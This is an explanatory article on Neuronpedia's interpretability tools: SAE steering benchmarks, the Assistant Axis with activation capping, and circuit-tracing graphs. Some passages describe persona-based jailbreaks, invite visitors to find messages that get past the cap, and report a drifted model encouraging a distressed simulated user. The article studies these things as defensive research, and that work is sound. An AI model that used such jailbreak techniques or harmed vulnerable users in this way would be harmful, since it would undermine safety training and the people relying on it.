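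Wu and colleagues compared SAE features with several other ways to make a model talk about a concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. DiffMean takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns one direction that can both detect the concept and produce it. LoRA, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 all learned from a set of examples for each concept.

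| Model and layer | SAE features | DiffMean | ReFT-r1 | LoRA | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 0.602 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 1.072 |
| **Average** | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.894 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features on average. The gap between DiffMean and SAE features was much smaller. At layer 31 of the larger model, DiffMean's win rate against SAE features was only 52%, counting ties as half. SAE features scored higher than some methods that learn from labelled examples, including steering with a probe's direction, which scored 0.098.

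For every steering method, answers became less relevant as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so too much strength also made the concept harder to find in the text.

Poor labels explain part of the result. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. In a second test, each method had to detect the concept in a text. The test was scored by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Features chosen by their Neuronpedia labels scored 0.695. When the researchers instead picked the feature that best separated their example texts, the score rose to 0.917.

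But those better detectors steered no better, averaging 0.157 against 0.165. So a more accurate label for what activates a feature would not have been enough for steering, which requires knowing what the feature does to the output.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues based their reply on this difference and gave each feature two scores. For the input score, they took the tokens on which the feature is most active and calculated what share of them also appear among its top 20 output tokens. They used activations that Neuronpedia had already stored.

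The output score comes from an experiment. The model reads the neutral words "In my experience," while the researchers strongly amplify the feature. They then look at whichever of the feature's 20 output tokens the model now ranks highest, and calculate

P = (1 − r / V) · p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If a token goes from almost no chance to the top rank with a probability of 0.4, the score is about 0.4. This takes roughly one run of the model per feature and no example texts.

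Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and this pattern was reversed in the last third. Excluding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the sample.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using only features above a given output score.

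| Test | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. Their scores were already higher without the filter, and adding it raised them by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the language model that judged the replies. If so, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher in their set-up, but the table compares the new SAE results with the old results for those methods.

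The filter also makes the comparison uneven, because it drops every concept whose feature has a weak effect, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. A user who wants to steer towards a dropped concept would still have no good feature for it.

### Labelling features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature in an SAE, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that its activity predicted best. They kept only tags that occurred at least 50 times and features with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

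At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The features nearly matched prompting on the concept score, so most of the gap came from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

They also steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using Neuronpedia's labels, and report results largely consistent with AxBench. This makes it less likely that an easier test explains their higher scores. Better labels don't fully explain the scores either, because the features their method selected still steered better than random ones when they kept Neuronpedia's original labels. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which is surprising given how much Arad and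 colleagues emphasize it.

However, the tags were probably easier concepts, since they are simple topics such as "baseball" and prompting also scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's labels. The LoRA results come from AxBench's own concepts, not from these tags. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs.

The judge, a language model, made mistakes that could have lowered the scores. When steered with a feature for Spain, the model wrote a Spanish comment inside computer code, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat more generous ratings than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

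### Where the dispute stands

The three tests differ in more than their choice of features:

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | Random sample of Neuronpedia's labels | The same source, without features that have a weak effect | Stack Exchange tags that match a feature well |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
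| Steering operation | Adds the direction | Raises the feature's activation, then uses the SAE's reconstruction | Sets the feature to a fixed value and keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Another difference Jørgensen and Hansen mention, in how they chose the steering strength, probably explains little. They say they chose a separate strength for each feature while AxBench used one for all, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose it separately for each concept.

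These results are compatible. AxBench shows that someone who picks a feature on Neuronpedia by its label should expect weak steering, while the two replies show that some features steer well and that there are ways to find them. No test has put SAE features ahead of prompting, so someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball should use a prompt. Researchers also steer models to test ideas about what is inside them, so the comparison with prompting doesn't by itself settle whether SAEs are useful.

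Adding more features doesn't reliably close the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features on three tasks, steering with increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones. The results didn't keep improving with any of the rankings, because lower-ranked features that had little effect, or even the opposite effect, eventually outweighed the useful ones.

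### Finding the Assistant Axis

The best-known steering demonstration on Neuronpedia from 2026 doesn't use an SAE feature. It uses the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how far a chat model is behaving like its usual helpful assistant and how far like some other character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

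1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. With five versions of the instruction and 240 questions, this gave 1,200 replies per role. The model also answered the same questions as its normal self.
2. A language model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers discarded roles with fewer than 10 suitable replies.
3. For each remaining role, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the suitable replies.
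4. They took the average for the normal assistant and subtracted the average of the roles that the model had fully played.

This is the same kind of calculation as DiffMean in AxBench. As a check, the researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. So the difference between the assistant and other characters appears to be a major one inside these models, not just a product of the subtraction.

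Steering along the direction changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered further away, the models often became theatrical or mystical. Steering towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The jailbreaks used here were instructions to play a character who would comply.

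### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant could make a model worse at other things, so Lu and colleagues intervene only when the model drifts too far. Their rule for activation capping is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product that measures how far h lies along it, and τ is the threshold. The rule moves h exactly to the threshold only if v has length 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies.

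If v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 4 and h = (5, 5), then ⟨h, v⟩ = 7. This is above the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If h is (3, −1) instead, then ⟨h, v⟩ = 1, which is 3 below the threshold. The rule adds 3v and gives (4.8, 1.4), whose component along the axis is 4. Although the rule is called a cap, it sets a lower limit, so it stops the model from moving too far away from the assistant but doesn't restrict movement towards it.

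The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they measured across ordinary and role-playing replies, which was close to the average for the normal assistant. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token.

They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreak prompts. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. The models did about as well as before on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

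This is a large effect, but far from complete protection. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful replies to about 26% to 35% of the prompts. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the effect, though they later checked the chosen settings on separate conversations.

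In one of those conversations, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and talked about leaving the world behind. Without capping, the model encouraged this. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Another language model played the user, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations may differ. They also didn't test reasoning models or any of the most capable models of the time.

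The axis measures distance from the assistant rather than harm. Roles such as "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Capping therefore also restricts harmless characters.

### What the public demonstration adds

In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced a public version on Neuronpedia, built with Anthropic (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Visitors chat with an ordinary and a capped copy of Llama 3.3 70B side by side and see how far each reply lies along the axis. They can open prepared conversations or write their own, and share the results.

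Writing new conversations is more valuable than seeing the few prepared ones, which add little to the paper because most of them presumably show the method working. The paper's tests used a fixed set of jailbreaks, but a visitor can read a capped reply and change the next message to get around the cap. The announcement invites people to try this and describes the capped model as "not unbreakable of course".

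Visitors can also look for side effects that the benchmarks would miss. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice tend to move a model away from the assistant, but none of their four benchmarks tests creative writing. A visitor could ask both copies for a story told by a bitter old sailor and see whether the capped copy's is duller. A few shared chats can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because people share the most striking ones.

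Switching languages is another useful test. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set with English replies don't transfer to other languages. It measured how far Qwen's normal state in each language lies above or below the English threshold. In languages where the normal state lies below the threshold, capping would alter the model's replies even when the model hadn't drifted. The demonstration runs Llama, which may behave differently, but anyone who speaks a second language can check.

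## How are circuit-tracing graphs made and read?

Neuronpedia has a circuit tracer for studying how a model combined its own features to reach an answer, which pushing the model in one direction through steering doesn't show. The tracer works on one output token at a time. The user enters a prompt, and the tool draws an attribution graph that shows which features contributed to the model's next token and estimates how strongly each one affected the others.

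*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Anthropic researchers developed it on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it can work on any open-weight model that has trained transcoders.

### From a prompt to a graph

Tracing causes through a language model is difficult because many of its parts are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. The method gets around this by building a simplified copy of the model for a single prompt:

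1. Transcoders replace the MLPs, so the computation passes through features instead of neurons.
2. The software freezes the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token position reads from earlier ones. It records them while the original model processes the prompt, then treats them as constants.
3. It does the same with normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before a layer reads it.
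4. It adds back whatever part of each MLP's output the transcoders failed to reproduce. The graph shows this part as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs that could explain it.
5. It computes the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error node on later features and on the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
6. It removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

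The user then groups features that play similar roles.

After step 4, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The frozen values and added errors guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the MLPs. Without those values and errors, the copy is much less accurate. In the 18-layer model, the best set of transcoders agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only 50% of test cases, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones.

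Freezing makes every remaining connection between two features linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = d_s · (J e_t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder direction, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The matrix J combines all the frozen paths from the source to the target. The residual stream carries a vector forward at the same position without changing it. An attention head that carries the vector to another position multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and by the head's fixed matrix.

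Suppose that a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 on the token "Dallas" and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). At the last token of the prompt, a "say Austin" feature has the encoder direction (0.5, 1.5). The only path between them is an attention head with a frozen weight of 0.5, which otherwise copies the vector unchanged. The edge is then

4 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 3.0

### A toy graph

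The table below puts this edge into a small graph, with invented numbers. Each row lists the inputs to one node.

| Target | From "Dallas" | From "capital" | From Texas | From say Austin | From error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 4.0 | | | | | 4.0 |
| say Austin | | 1.5 | 3.0 | | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Output "Austin" | 2.0 | | | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. If there are no offsets or thresholds, the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the "say Austin" feature has an activation of 5.

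To read the graph, a user starts at the output and follows the largest edges backwards. Most of the score for "Austin" comes from the "say Austin" node. That node gets most of its input from the "Texas" node, which gets its input from "Dallas". Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to the output, and some of the score comes from the error node.

A node can affect the output by several routes, so the software also calculates its total influence. It first divides the size of each edge by the sum of the sizes of all edges into the same target. If N is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

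B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers routes with two steps, and so on. In the toy graph, the influences on the output are:

| Node | Calculation | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| say Austin | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "Dallas" | 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Texas | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Error | 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.26 |
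| "capital" | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |

Influence doesn't depend on the sign of an edge. A feature that strongly opposes "Austin" would rank as high as one that supports it equally strongly, so the user has to check which edges are negative.

Pruning relies on this ranking. By default, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. With these settings, a graph typically keeps about one in ten of its nodes and one in 500 of its edges.

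### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than at error nodes. In the toy graph, this is

(0.56 + 0.18) / (0.56 + 0.18 + 0.26) = 0.74

The completeness score considers each node that has inputs and asks what share of them comes from something other than an error. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. The output has a weight of 1:

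(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 1.0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.87

Completeness is usually higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. When an error node feeds into an early feature, completeness counts the error against that feature alone, while the replacement score counts all the influence the error passes on to the output.

The site has shown both scores below the subgraph since November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It gives them for the full graph and for the subgraph, the set of nodes a user has selected. The usual calculation counts any feature the user leaves out as error. Leaving Texas out of the toy graph turns its edge of 3.0 into error, so the replacement score falls from 0.74 to 0.38 and completeness from 0.87 to 0.61.

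Completeness also shows what a graph loses through pruning. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four sizes. The graph traced how the model finished an acronym for the fictional "International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves far more of the inputs unexplained.

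Neither score measures whether the labels are right or whether the original model relies on the same steps. Researchers have to test that by changing features in the original model.

### The Dallas example

The best-known graph on Neuronpedia shows how Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could simply have learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together.

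Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, link to a version of the graph on the site in which they have grouped the main features by hand:

| Group | Features | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6, from layers 4 to 20 | "Dallas" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The last group includes feature 5943 in layer 21, apparently the same feature that Lin's method had labelled "cities". Its specific role in the graph is to help produce the name of a capital.

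The Texas group suggests that the model takes the intermediate step. However, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Neuronpedia's August 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, reports that the graph also contains shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that don't pass through Texas. So both explanations seem to be partly right.

To test the Texas step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They report these probabilities for a slightly reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

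| Next token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| " Austin" | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| " Sacramento" | below 0.036 | 0.303 |

Visitors can do similar tests on the site. In one demonstration, Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, changed one step at a time:

| Change | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress the Texas group | Albany, the capital of New York |
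| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

The change to Sacramento is the most convincing result. Strong steering can damage a model in many ways, but random damage is unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers inserted. The second test helps rule out the possibility that features for a state always lead to the name of its capital, because without the "capital" group the model named the state. Albany is weaker evidence. It suggests that the model was still set to output a state capital but had lost the information about which one, but several other explanations would also fit.

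One reason for caution is that Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also point out that some agreement between a graph and an intervention is almost automatic. If attention stays frozen, suppressing Texas has to reduce its direct effect on "say Austin", since the graph's edge describes the same fixed connection. The real test is whether the effect continues to later features and the output as predicted. It did in the Dallas case, but this doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcuts.

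### What the 2025 release added

When Anthropic published the method in March 2025, it shared the code for viewing graphs, but there was no public software for computing them. Two participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote a library called circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, and the library and the Neuronpedia version both came out on 29 May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

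The library needs only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them, because a full set of transcoders is often much larger than the model. Hanna and colleagues report that this allows circuit tracing in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Gemma 2 2B fits on Google Colab's free GPUs.

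Neuronpedia users can generate a graph without writing code, and Lin wrote in June 2025 that it takes a few seconds. At first the site could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. Pointing at a node brings up the feature's label and page, which the library doesn't provide on its own. The site also displays Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but visitors can't generate new ones because the model's weights aren't public.

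Researchers with other models or software can upload their graphs. Goodfire contributed one for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI contributed one for a small research model. To make this possible, the site defines a shared file format, which Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* sets out in full. Every file must contain:

- the model's name and the prompt, both as text and as tokens
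- a list of nodes, each with its layer, position, type and label
- a list of links, each with a source, a target and a weight
- a section for saved display settings, such as selected nodes and groups

A validator on the same page reports missing fields and errors. It checks only the format, so a file can pass even if its graph is wrong.

Users can share a graph or subgraph by copying its web address, which records the nodes they selected and how they grouped them. Someone who doubts an interpretation can open the link, inspect the features in each group and regroup them. In the Dallas graph, for example, a reader can check whether all six "Texas" features fit that label.

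### Cross-layer transcoders and more models

Neuronpedia's first graphs used per-layer transcoders, each of which stands in for one MLP. Anthropic's original graphs used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

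where a_k contains the feature activations at layer k and W_dec(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs simpler when many layers repeat the same information. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. A shorter path also has fewer places where a missing feature could interrupt it.

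But the simpler graph can be less faithful to the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, a pattern missing from the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about how it reaches the answer.

The two types can also have very different scores on the same prompt. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these values:

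| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With per-layer transcoders, nearly two thirds of the influence on "telephone" began at error nodes, though completeness hardly differed.

Researchers from several organisations later compared many designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the *Research Landscape* post describes per-layer ones as not dramatically worse. In one surprising negative result, further training made a set of transcoders together imitate GPT-2's output more closely, but their average replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So copying a model's output more accurately doesn't necessarily produce graphs with smaller errors.

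The main argument for the per-layer type is that it needs less memory and computing time. A cross-layer feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, so memory use rises quickly with the depth of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training two million cross-layer features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, and that training five million for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

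Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B became publicly available in August 2025, and circuit-tracer added support for them the same month. Since November 2025, Neuronpedia users have been able to regenerate a Gemma 2 2B graph with the other type of transcoder and compare the two graphs. A step that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of one transcoder design.

The site also added Qwen3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, in August 2025. Lin hoped users would compare the written reasoning with what happens inside the model. At the time, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens, which left room for only a few sentences of reasoning.

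### What other groups found

In the *Research Landscape* post, researchers at Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report that they reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. The graphs generally made sense, but they lacked some pieces and included features that nobody could interpret, and the behaviours were often less interesting than those in Claude. The replication isn't fully independent, since Ameisen and Lindsey were among the post's main contributors. But EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own software, so the results don't depend on one program.

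For example, Hanna and colleagues reproduced a finding about languages. Gemma 2 2B seems to represent the idea of basketball separately from the language of its answer. They gave it the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. It normally continued in Spanish, but when they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values, it continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

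Another study covered in the post looked at how Llama 3.2 1B processes the ambiguous phrase "Because the suspect changed the file". "The file" can be what the suspect changed, or it can be the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". Graphs revealed features that track where a clause ends and which word is the subject. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

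Some findings were harder to interpret. When a model had to rhyme with "bent", the graph contained features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as one for the rhyming sound. The post leaves open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder split one rule into pieces.

Goodfire used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The resulting graph differed somewhat from the mechanism described in earlier research. Some features were active only for a narrow range of starting years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The post suggests that the narrow features result from training transcoders to be sparse.

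### Errors and faithfulness

Error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits, as the *Research Landscape* post confirms. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how a model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not tell from the graph what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders probably do badly on such text because it is so unlike their training data. This limits the method's use for studying jailbreaks, which often rely on unusual text.

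Even a graph with few errors describes the simplified copy, and the original model may work differently. To check how well the two agree, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model one at a time, using 20 prompts. They compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with how much those later features changed when it was removed. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large.

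They also made the same changes in the copy and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer. Claims that one feature affects another nearby are therefore safer than claims about a chain that runs through most of the model.

### Attention, and graphs that include it

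Circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. In the Dallas graph, information about Texas reaches the last token from the position of "Dallas", but the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to that position.

For some prompts, the graph omits the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt". The graph traced the model's output, "Sally", back to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show the step that located the word after the first "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II traced the answer "B" back to the letter beside the correct year, but not to any step that identified the year as correct. The researchers found many such cases, in which their graphs were "essentially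 useless".

Attention is harder to trace because it depends on two positions. An attention head compares a vector from the position it is updating with a vector from a position it may draw information from. If each vector is a sum of features, the result is a sum over all pairs of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, a single comparison by one head involves 10,000 pairs.

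The research group OpenMOSS has since developed a way to include attention in the graphs. The method replaces the attention layers with a sparse version called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention), just as transcoders replace the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. LORSA features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

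When a user selects a triangle, the site lists the features that contributed most to the choice of which position to read from. The list includes features at the reading position, features at the position being read, and the strongest pairs. Some of these features may be too weak to appear in the graph, so the file format stores them separately. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the list could pair a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the text with a feature for "the word after Aunt" at "Sally". The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but no scores. LORSA adds another approximation that could be wrong.

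### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. The *Research Landscape* post compares it to a record of a program's execution rather than the program itself. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

In Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59, one path worked out the last digit, while others estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last-digit path from the size-estimating paths, but it did not fully show what either kind computes.

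Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The graphs show separate features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", but no helix. The *Research Landscape* post says that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. It proposes merging graphs from many prompts or training transcoders that preserve such structures.

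Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even where their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and knowledge of a famous person suppresses them, so the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan gives no sign that they exist. To study this, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked for features active in only one case.

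### Grouping features by hand

Most published graphs depend on groups of features that a person has chosen. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. Their differences might matter in another prompt.

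Grouping is hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. The same researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Several features promoted that word, but none was active on all 12 prompts. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried worked well enough, and they acknowledge that grouping by hand is slow and somewhat subjective.

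Any mistakes in the labels also carry over to the groups. Few subjects allow a check as complete as the one for addition, where the researchers could test features on every pair of numbers up to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features when relying on example texts alone. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

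Giuseppe Birardi has since automated much of the grouping for graphs about US capitals by testing how each feature responds to short additional prompts. Neuronpedia reports that the groups were easier to interpret than those from a purely geometric method. The subgraphs had a completeness score of about 0.83 but a replacement score of about 0.54, so nearly half of the influence on the output came from errors or from features that the groups left out.

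## Who uses Neuronpedia, and what research did it make easier?

Neuronpedia publishes few figures about its own use. On 13 June 2025, Lin reported that the site had recently set a record of 100,000 API calls in one day, and that users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs. The graph tool was then 15 days old, so users had made an average of about 330 graphs a day. The site's newsletters of November 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 give no newer totals.

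Neither figure measures how many people were involved, because a program can make thousands of calls for one person. In the same newsletter, Lin announced higher API limits for a few researchers, so a small number of accounts may have produced much of the traffic. A single study could also have produced much of it. For example, the probe-prompting project described below typically measures 200 to 700 features on four or five prompts for each graph, or 800 to 3,500 measurements per graph. At one call per measurement, 50 graphs would need 40,000 to 175,000 calls.

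The counts also don't show whether anyone learned anything from the results. Papers that used the site are better evidence, because their authors usually describe what they got from it.

### Looking up features

The simplest use of Neuronpedia is to look up a feature found by other means. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to choose a small set of examples for instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Its researchers ranked features for two combinations of model and dataset, and the same four ranked highest both times. They looked up what those four represent on Neuronpedia, which hosts Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models.

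This didn't help much. Features 1198, 329 and 1067 had no activating texts, and feature 329 had no label either. Feature 480 had both, but it was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its label. The researchers also describe the cost of generating new labels as a barrier, but the missing activation records were probably the bigger obstacle. The site's labelling methods need those records, and a handful of labels should cost very little.

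*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares how language models and people anchor the meaning of abstract concepts. The paper identifies features in Gemma 3 4B for categories such as sensory experience and links to Neuronpedia pages so that readers can inspect them. At the time, the site covered only layers 9, 16, 22 and 29 of this model. It often lacked the features with the highest correlations, so in those cases the paper links to the best available substitutes rather than its strongest evidence.

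In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, the researchers wrote their own labels from activating texts and used Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This was sensible because the quality of labels varies a lot.

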